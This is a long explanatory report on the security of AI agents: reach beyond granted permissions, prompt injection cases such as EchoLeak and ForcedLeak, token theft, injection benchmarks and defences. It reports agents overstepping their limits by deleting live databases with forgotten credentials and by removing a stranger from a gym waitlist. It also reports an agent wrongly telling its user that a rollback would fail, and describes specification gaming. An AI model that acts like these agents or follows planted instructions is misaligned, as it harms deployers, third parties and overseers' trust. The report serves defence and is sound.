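Reach is a worst case, and most agents will never follow most of their paths. The graph also doesn't show whether an agent's current tools can use a key, which is a matter of capability. If the invoice agent's tools work only with its four systems, it can read the build-server key but can't present it to the server until an engineer adds a tool for running short programs. By contrast, a firewall that blocks all traffic from the agent's machine to the build server removes an arrow from the graph, because the agent couldn't get in even with the key.

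### Access that nobody chose to grant

A forgotten key is only one source of extra reach. Companies need an audit to find the others, some of which come from how they set up their agents.

One risk is permission inheritance, in which an agent takes on the access of the person who built it and passes that access on to everyone who uses the agent. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. They report that agents in large companies usually run under their creator's account. An interviewee in healthcare described how an employee with access to patients' health records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access. The colleague could then get the records by asking the agent. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that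 someone without that authority can use.

In the graph, the new arrow runs from the colleague's account to the agent. Her permissions haven't changed, so someone reviewing her account would find nothing wrong. If the creator is later promoted and gains access to more records, the agent and everyone who shares it also gain that access.

The interviewee explained how a breach could happen but did not report one. Ten interviews also can't establish how common the arrangement is, and both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. But the mechanism follows from how accounts work, and a company can test for it in a few minutes by having someone ask a shared agent for a dummy record they don't have access to. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted diagrams of these connections, and one asked to see what an application could reach two or three steps away.

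An agent also gets access from the environment it runs in, whatever its task. Security engineers call this ambient authority. The container with API keys in its settings was one example, and Goel describes a less obvious one involving build servers. A development agent may run in a tightly confined container, but if it can start a job on a build server, that job runs with the server's privileges, which may include production credentials and the right to install software. The agent can write a script, start a job that runs it, and read the log, which may contain tokens. An agent with permission to start a build may therefore be able to do much of what the build server can.

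Goel also tested ambient authority in a small experiment with an agent built on GPT-5.1. With secrets in its environment, the agent accessed and leaked them in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets, it leaked none in ten further runs and still completed its task every time. A build script also sent secrets out of the system in ten out of ten runs, and a policy check on the scripts stopped this completely. The experiment used one model and artificial tasks that Goel designed to bring out the problem, so the 100% rates do not indicate how often this happens in practice. The drop to zero is more informative because it came from removing the agent's access to the secrets, without changing the model.

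Agents can also extend each other's reach. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly, provided the connection spans sufficiently distant or sensitive parts of the company. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it may do itself plus everything the agents downstream of it may do. Suppose the company replaces the clerk who releases payments with a second agent. The invoice agent still can't release money, but it writes the drafts the second agent uses to decide whether to pay. If a misleading draft can get the second agent to release a payment, releasing payments is within the invoice agent's reach, and a review of either agent alone would miss this.

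Parisel's method is deliberately cautious. It treats communication links between agents as two-way and assumes that an agent might obtain any action available further along a path. This will probably raise a lot of false alarms in a company with many connected agents. The method is better suited to choosing which pairs of agents to examine than to estimating what will happen.

### Harmless steps that leak data together

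Tools that are harmless separately can do harm in combination, which is called composition. For example, a manager might reasonably let an assistant read internal reports, summarise text and send email if each were considered on its own. Together, these abilities allow the assistant to email a summary of a confidential report to an outsider, using only the tools it was supposed to have.

A list of permissions tends to hide what an agent can do by combining them, because it has one line for each system and doesn't show what may pass between systems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that access to a document need not include permission to send it. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two graphs, one recording who has passed authority to whom and the other recording where information came from and where it can go.

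The second graph shows a possible way for the invoice agent to pass information outside the company, even though it has no permission to send email. Suppose each draft payment includes a short reference, which the bank forwards to the supplier. If the agent copied one supplier's discount terms from the mailbox into the reference on another supplier's payment, and the clerk checked only the name and the amount, the company would disclose a confidential price.

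Leaks like this can happen without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an employee's weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge in the bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and a query in the search history about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It infers that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report to the employee's manager.

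Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 test cases in which several tool results together revealed a sensitive conclusion that none revealed alone. Six agents completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Telling the agents to be careful raised a combined score for completing the task and protecting privacy by only about 3.4 points, from an average of 20.4 out of 100. Every case contained a secret to disclose, so the 88.6% is not an estimate of how often agents leak sensitive information in ordinary work.

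In the test cases, each tool result that contributed to the secret also contained something the task needed, so an administrator who removed any one of the tools would have stopped the agent from doing its job. Tool-by-tool permissions therefore can't prevent this kind of leak. Preventing it requires controlling what the agent puts in its answer or who receives the answer.

### A stronger model with the same permissions

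Suppose the vendor replaces the invoice agent's model with a stronger one. Nobody at the company changes the agent's permissions, and the build-server key is still in the folder. The harness includes a tool for running short programs, which the finance systems team added so the agent could open unusual file formats.

When an invoice arrived from a supplier that wasn't on the vendor list, the old model searched the mailbox, found nothing and flagged the invoice for a clerk. It had come across the engineer's script but never used the key in it. Given a similar invoice, the new model can work out that the key opens the build server, that the build server can query the customer database, and that the supplier may also be a customer with its details on file.

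The agent has four systems by permission and seven in its reach, both before and after the change. Its capability has grown, because the new model could complete a route on which the old one would have stalled. Its propensity is unknown. The new model may be more inclined to ask the clerk, and it will probably misread fewer invoices, so the replacement could make the company safer overall. But the months of clean logs came from the old model and are weak evidence about the new one. A company that reviews only permissions would find that nothing had changed. (This is one form of authority drift, a change over time in what a deployed agent is able or allowed to do, without a fresh review.)

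The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run tests that come close to this thought experiment. It built a simulated company network and asked a series of models to attack it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the network, which has about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, some of which involve stealing credentials and using them to move between machines, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). A model that gets further has therefore followed more of the paths in a reach graph.

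AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares models on this network with a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. On average, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Both models were tested on the same network, so the difference came from capability. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so a deployer can also make an agent more capable by raising its token limit.

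Later models went further. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to read much into that difference alone, but the newer version also solved a second network that no model had solved before. AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new model release. A company that reviews its agents only when the model's name changes could therefore miss a large increase in capability.

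These tests measure what a model can do when it is told to attack and given hacking tools. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The invoice agent is told to prepare payments, and the tests don't measure how often it would try to reach the build server. Still, the results make it unwise to leave a path open on the assumption that no agent could follow it.

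### Whether access control settles the matter

A security engineer might object that a model's capability and propensity don't matter if the agent can't open the customer database. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) defends this view on the grounds that an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes. The agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions the task needs when assigning it and withhold the rest.

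Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, go further, claiming that authorisation, rather than the model's alignment, should control agents. They propose that companies authorise specific effects instead of access to tools. Permission to send email leaves open which email and to whom, whereas permission for an effect can be limited to disclosing one particular summary to Alice. Under their proposal, every tool comes with a signed description of each call's possible effects, and a checkpoint refuses any call whose effects exceed what the company has authorised. If a document contains the text "also copy Bob" and the model tries to obey it, the checkpoint blocks the message.

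Their central proof is short. Writing ⊆ for "all lie within", it comes down to this:

actual effects of a call ⊆ declared effects of that call ⊆ effects in the grant

The first part holds if the tool descriptions are complete, and the second holds if every call has to pass a checkpoint. When both conditions are met, nothing can happen outside the grant, and the proof doesn't depend on the model.

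The objection is right about the outer limit. If no other path leads to the customer database, removing the build-server key protects it from the old model, the new one and any later one. No test of the model's behaviour could give the same assurance. A deployer has good reason to reduce an agent's reach first, because it can do this itself and the protection will survive a change of model.

But the company has to know where the limit is. The head of accounts payable believed she had granted access to four systems, but the agent could reach seven. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that descriptions of outside services may be wrong and that a single service without a checkpoint leaves a gap. They also cite a 2026 study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 40% of which exposed tools without authentication. The same researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.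 A company's internal servers may be better, but few companies should assume that every call passes a working checkpoint. Wei and Xiong have not yet measured how their design performs in deployment.

Wei and Xiong also say that their proof does not determine which of the permitted effects occur, how often, or in what order. In their example, an agent can write a report from approved records either on the company's own machines or by sending the records to an outside analysis service. Software can calculate the exact minimum permissions for the second plan, but those permissions are still excessive because the first plan requires no disclosure. Someone or something has to choose the first plan, and in an agent that choice is usually left to the model.

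Companies use agents for tasks they can't fully specify in advance, so a useful grant of permissions nearly always leaves the model some choices. A company could try to close the remaining gap by fixing every detail, down to the supplier, account and amount of each draft, but then it could use a script instead. The expense-report assistant needed all its tools, and the harm came from what it chose to write.

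Removing the key and closing any other paths to the build server would bring the invoice agent's reach back to the four systems it needs. The new model could still misread an amount, match an invoice to the wrong supplier or put the wrong text in a payment reference. The company would have to test the model on its own invoices to find out how often it makes these mistakes.

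## When outsiders steer an agent that has legitimate access

The invoice agent can misread an amount or match the wrong supplier on its own, but outsiders can also try to influence what it does. It reads whatever arrives in the accounts-payable mailbox, so anyone who knows the address can send it instructions without having an account at the company or breaking into anything. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, a term they were using long before large language models existed.

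### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run. The compiler was stored in a system directory and kept a file of usage statistics there, so Tymshare allowed it to write to files in that directory. Customers could also name a file for the compiler to save debugging output in.

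Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The compiler passed the file's name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler had the right to write there. It did, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. Tymshare had given it the right to write statistics, and each customer lent it the right to write to that customer's files. The compiler could not indicate which authority it was using for a particular request. Checking for forbidden file names would not have worked well, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers had good reason to write there. Tymshare then let programs choose explicitly between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

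Hardy's preferred solution is to give the program a reference that identifies one file and grants permission to write to it. (He calls this a "capability", which is unrelated to an AI model's capabilities.) A customer would have to supply such a reference for the file that receives the debugging output, and no customer would have one for the billing file.

The invoice agent is in a similar position to the compiler. A supplier has no right to read the vendor list or create payments, but the agent can do both, and it acts on what the supplier writes. Hardy's solution would help to some extent. The harness could give the agent a reference to one supplier's record instead of the right to search the whole list, so no email could lead the agent to another supplier's details. But an agent's model chooses which reference to use for which purpose as it runs, after reading text that an outsider wrote,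 whereas Tymshare's programmers could settle those choices for the compiler in advance.

### Why prompt injection works

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The text could be in an email, a web page or a scanned invoice, and it may be invisible to people. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

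David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains why comparing the two attacks can mislead. SQL is a language for database commands. A badly built website inserts a visitor's entry directly into a command, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the entry separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command.

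Language models have no equivalent separation. The harness joins the instructions, the tool descriptions and the email into one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can label the email as data, train the model to prioritize the deployer's instructions, or scan incoming text for suspicious phrases. These measures reduce the risk, but the model still processes everything the same way, and an attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction.

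David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks a complete fix may never come. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who can get text to the model could use every tool it has. He also warns that companies could repeat with language models the mistake many websites made with SQL. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after those sites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves.

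One rule he recommends is that a model's privileges should drop to those of any outside party whose content it reads. A stranger who emails the company can't read the vendor list, so under this rule the invoice agent couldn't read it either while handling the stranger's email. It then couldn't match invoices to suppliers, which is most of its job. To follow the rule, a deployer has to split the work between separate models or programs.

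### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

People most easily overlook the ways an agent can send data out, because almost any web request can carry data, including a request for an image. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Agents could email a user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could include images from outside websites, so opening an email could send data to an attacker.

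The invoice agent meets all three conditions. It reads confidential mail and the vendor list, and anyone can email it. Less obviously, it meets the third because the payment references it writes reach suppliers through the bank.

Willison's test is sometimes too strict because it doesn't depend on how much data could get out. If the payment system accepted only a short invoice number as the reference, an attacker could extract only a few characters per payment, yet the agent would still meet all three conditions. The test was meant only for data theft, so it is too lax if a deployer uses it for other harms. For example, an email could get the agent to draft a payment to a fraudster without the agent sending any data out.

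The difference matters because models can resist one kind of attack much better than another. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that wrote compliance documents from material containing planted instructions. With GPT-4o, an old model, data theft succeeded in 40% of trials and falsifying the content succeeded in 100%. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5, data theft succeeded in only 2% of trials, and three other types of attack each succeeded in 5% or less. But the average across all attack types was 10.7%, so if the test weighted five types equally, falsification must have succeeded about 45% of the time. False documents could harm an accounts department at least as much as leaked ones.

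### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test and covers more kinds of harm. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. "Change state" includes creating or altering records, so the rule covers payment fraud as well as data theft.

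The invoice agent has all three properties, since creating a draft changes the payment system. It satisfies the rule only because a clerk approves every payment. If she checks the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, she could still pay a criminal. Meta itself warns that users may confirm actions without checking them.

The rule can be too strict about small changes. Suppose another agent reads incoming invoices, compares them with the vendor list and marks duplicates with a coloured label. It has all three properties and would need supervision, although a wrong label does little harm. Meta does let an agent browse the web and then open internal systems once its outside communication is switched off.

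Readers can easily overestimate the protection the rule gives. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two properties "Safe", but Meta's text lists several risks the rule doesn't address, including excessive privileges and an agent's own mistakes. Meta's text also treats false information in an agent's answer as a less serious result of prompt injection. In accounts payable, false information can be enough for a fraud. An agent that could only read and report might falsely tell a clerk that a supplier had confirmed its new bank details, and the clerk would then enter them. Limiting an agent to trusted senders may not prevent this, because a criminal may have taken over a real supplier's mailbox.

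### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail and files. Companies had given Copilot the same access as the employee using it. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and put confidential details in the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then send those details to the attacker when it requested the image.

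The flaw exposed anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee. Cross (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. Companies that used Copilot had known what it could read, but not that an email nobody opened could direct it or that displaying an answer could send data out.

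A similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, which Noma Security named ForcedLeak, became public in September 2025. Companies had let the agent read their sales leads, some of which came from a public web form. Willison explains that an outsider could put instructions in the form, and the agent would follow them when an employee asked about that lead. Salesforce restricted which websites could supply images, but its list of approved sites included a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered that domain and received the leads' email addresses on their own server. Salesforce's customers could hardly have discovered the expired domain by reviewing the agent's permissions.

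Researchers found and demonstrated both flaws, so neither case shows how often criminals use injection successfully. Willison lists more than a dozen similar findings in well-known products since 2023, and writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route an attacker could use to send data out. But a vendor can't block that route for a company that connects several products on its own.

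### Stolen tokens

Attackers have caused some of the largest incidents involving AI products without using prompt injection. Salesloft's chat agent, Drift, talks to visitors on business websites. Many companies had connected it to their Salesforce customer records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. In August 2025, attackers who had stolen these tokens used them to copy data directly from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that this could have affected more than 700 organisations.

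The companies had given Drift access so it could record and look up sales contacts, but the attackers also obtained support tickets, which they searched for passwords and cloud keys. Many companies had evidently not known how many secrets their customers and staff had pasted into those tickets. They also could not see how secure Salesloft itself was, although a weakness there was enough to expose their records. The attackers had been inside Salesloft's code repositories months before they used the tokens.

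The cloud hosting company Vercel disclosed a related breach in April 2026. An employee had used a work Google account to sign up for an AI office tool from the start-up Context.ai and, according to Context.ai, had given the tool broad permissions. Vercel said an attacker who had compromised Context.ai took over the employee's Google account and used it to reach some of Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker could read customers' environment variables, which are settings that often include keys, unless the customers had marked them as sensitive.

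Context.ai said that Vercel as a company was not a customer. A Vercel employee had connected the tool individually, and Vercel's Google settings had allowed it. The employee had agreed to let the tool work with office documents, and probably did not know that this could expose Vercel's customers' keys.

Prompt injection and token theft can expose the same data, but they require different defences:

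| Question | Prompt injection | Token theft |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker need? | A way to put text in front of the agent | A copy of the agent's key or token |
| What chooses each action? | The model, influenced by the attacker's text | The attacker |
| Do the harness's checks apply? | Yes | No |
| Does a more resistant model help? | Yes | No |
| What stops an attack in progress? | Pausing the agent or removing its tools | Cancelling the token |

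A thief with the invoice agent's credential could read the mailbox and create draft payments without involving the model. Limits that exist only in the agent's instructions or harness would not stop the thief. The payment system would still require the clerk's approval before paying, regardless of who created the draft.

### Logs that look legitimate

An attacker can also take over a tool that an agent relies on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an imaginary company whose agent approves purchases and writes to vendors. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output.

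An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send carefully worded requests that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The agent is a confused deputy, since it uses its own authority on the attacker's behalf. Nothing triggers an alert, and the audit logs appear legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action under its own account.

The scenario is fictional, but the invoice agent's logs would have the same weakness. The entries could look identical whether the agent was handling a real invoice or following planted instructions. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read just before it acted. David C suggests that companies consider keeping the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He also recommends watching for failed calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to get an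 injection right.

### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. All 13 models failed at least some of the time, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so most real attackers would have a harder time. The models date from 2025, and later ones have replaced them.

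Newer tests give very different results. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, hides attacks in realistic office tasks and includes models released as recently as November 2026. *INFUSE* (2026) tests a wider mix of older and newer models. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections. Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in auto mode, where automated checks replace most requests for the user's approval. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

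| Test | Date | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| | | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| | | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
| | | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
| *INFUSE* | October 2026 | Average across models | 19.6% |
| OpenAI, reported by Cross | October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
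| Trajectory Labs for Anthropic, reported by Willison | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

The choice of model clearly matters, since PromptArmor found a gap of almost 90 points between models on the same tasks. Small differences deserve less attention, because the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap and PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks. Rates from different tests aren't comparable, because the tests use different attacks and definitions of success.

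The 720 attempts that produced no successes consisted of 72 scenarios with ten runs each. If repeated runs of a scenario usually end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and a true success rate of up to about 4% could still produce that result. The result is also weak evidence about kinds of attack the testers did not try. Within weeks, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Those samples are tiny, but an attacker needs only one method that works.

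Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the competition's lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and 200 strange emails to one company would probably attract attention, but an attacker could send one email to each of 200 companies. This is why Willison considers blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade in security, even though 99% reliability would be excellent for most of an agent's work.

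Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training agents on more prompt injection attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of variations on one attack, so a deployer should ask a vendor how varied its test attacks were as well as how many it ran.

### What the defences cost

System design can limit what an injection achieves even when the model follows it. In one design, CaMeL, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes the steps. A second model reads the untrusted material and can supply values to the program, but it can't change the steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is considerably more secure than several simpler defences in a standard test and that the loss of usefulness is "comparatively modest".

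The effect on the invoice agent would depend on how unusual its invoices are. Routine ones would go through as before. If a supplier was missing from the vendor list, the agent could look for a second trading name only if the plan, made before the agent read the mail, already included that search. Otherwise the invoice would go to a clerk. CaMeL also wouldn't stop the reading model from passing on a false amount, because that model is supposed to supply amounts.

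Another approach is to have software outside the model enforce rules on tool calls. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites 2025 results in which a system called Progent cut the rate of successful injections from 39.9% to 1.0% in one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% in another. Somebody has to write such rules and keep them up to date, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work. The low rates may not last, since Dziemian and colleagues point out that newer attacks have easily defeated defences against which attacks once had a reported success rate of zero.

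Blocking the routes by which an agent can send data out is often less disruptive. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the web requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't prevent planted text from influencing an answer, so it offers little protection against falsification. OpenAI's head of security says the mode sacrifices some functionality and isn't meant for everyone. Such restrictions can also have holes. In July Willison described how a researcher had used an exception in Claude's rules about web addresses to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the hole by removing the exception, so Claude could no longer follow links it found on the pages it fetched.

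Human approval takes time and may catch less than companies expect. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and the researchers replaced one routine permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89%. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it fits the common experience that people stop reading requests they see every few minutes. A clerk who compares finished payments with invoices has a more meaningful task than a developer approving commands, but after hundreds of invoices in a month she may not be much more attentive.

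She doesn't have to catch everything if the payment system takes each account number from the vendor list, which the agent can't edit. A planted instruction could still lead the agent to draft a payment for the wrong amount, but the money would go to a supplier the company already knows. But a supplier who really has changed banks must wait for a clerk to phone the number on file and update the list by hand.

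## When an agent does what nobody asked for

An agent can also do a lot of harm without any outsider's help. Journalists tend to say that such an agent "went rogue", but the phrase covers at least four problems with different remedies.

### Four kinds of unrequested action

| Kind | What happens | Example with the invoice agent | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | The agent attempts the right task and gets it wrong | It reads 1,450 as 14,500 | Tests on past invoices and a clerk's check |
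| Misread instruction | The agent does something other than what the person meant | Told to draft payments for everything "due this month", it picks the invoices dated this month | A clearer instruction, or a question before it starts |
| Specification gaming | The agent meets the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose | Told to leave no invoice without a draft, it assigns unknown suppliers to the closest name on the vendor list | A better measure of success |
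| Overstepping | The agent uses access that nobody meant it to use | It uses the build-server key to look up a supplier in the customer database | Removing the access |

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes specification gaming as finding loopholes that "technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intention". ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* repeats an example from the guidance ASD wrote with partner agencies. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates, presumably because installing them means restarting machines.

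If the invoice agent assigns an invoice to the wrong supplier, the log may not show whether it misread the name or found an easy way to clear the queue. The remedy depends on which happened. A more accurate model should misread fewer names, but it may be just as likely to take a shortcut that its instructions reward, and better at finding one.

One incident can also involve several kinds, because agents build on their own errors. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata points out that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it.

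### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that he had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent could still run commands on the live database, and it deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

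Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He said Replit was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could only plan. The separation matters most because an agent working on a new feature then cannot reach the live data, whereas the freeze had evidently depended on the agent obeying it.

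Something similar happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database, which was stored on that volume.

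Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything. The invoice agent's build-server key poses the same risk, since both are forgotten credentials in a file that an agent can read. PocketOS had meant the agent to work in staging, but it could also reach the live database. The agent overstepped when it used the token. It also wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, according to the explanation it wrote afterwards.

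The hosting provider, Railway, confirmed that the agent had used a valid token to delete the volume, but disputed Crane's claim that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest access available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. He also explains that a deletion made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while one made through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. Its chief executive nevertheless blamed a "rogue customer AI", according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's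 report includes no answer from either.

On the Saturday, car-rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. On the Sunday, Crane reached Railway's chief executive, whose staff restored everything within half an hour from separate disaster backups. Until then, PocketOS hadn't known that the deletion could be reversed.

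Lemkin also believed for a while that his data was gone, because the agent told him so. A deployer should check with the provider and review its own logs before accepting an agent's account of the damage. It should be equally careful with an agent's account of its motives. Both agents apologized and explained themselves when their users confronted them, and the Replit agent said it had panicked. A model generates these explanations the same way it generates any other answer, so they are poor evidence of why the agent acted.

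### Amazon and the Kiro dispute

The cause of a December 2025 disruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is disputed. The Financial Times, citing employees, linked it to Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate an environment. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* adds that one of the newspaper's sources said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

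Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The disruption affected one service, used to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

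Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a much weaker source, adds that Kiro had taken on the engineer's permissions and so avoided the usual sign-off by several people.

Amazon presents "AI error" and "access error" as alternatives, but the damage needed both. In symbols:

P(damage) = P(access) × P(action | access)

The first factor on the right side of the equation is the chance that the agent has access it shouldn't have. The second is the chance that it then does something destructive. Amazon's explanation is about the access and the employees' account is about the action, so both can be true. In its post, Amazon does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

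Amazon's better argument is that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. This is true of access, since an engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the live environment. But if engineers almost never do this to fix a fault, their judgement was acting as a safeguard, even though no policy mentioned it. A company that gives an agent the same account removes that safeguard without changing any permissions. The public evidence doesn't show how an engineer would have handled this fault, so we can't tell from it how much Kiro is to blame.

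Commercial interests also affect how companies describe these incidents. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed the settings, while Railway, which sells hosting, blamed the customer's agent. The access explanation is usually more useful to a deployer, which can correct its own permissions the same day but can't retrain the model. The agent still needs attention, however. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so that another person can stop a harmful action the permissions would allow.

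### Harm to people outside the company

The incidents at Replit, PocketOS and AWS damaged systems that the deployer ran or paid for. An agent that uses the web can also harm strangers, and the deployer may be unable to repair the harm.

An Australian man named Andrew asked his agent, a Claude model running in the open-source harness OpenClaw, to book gym classes. The agent found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. It reported that it had removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. He told it to undo this, but the agent couldn't restore the other member in the booking software, so that person would have to rejoin at the back.

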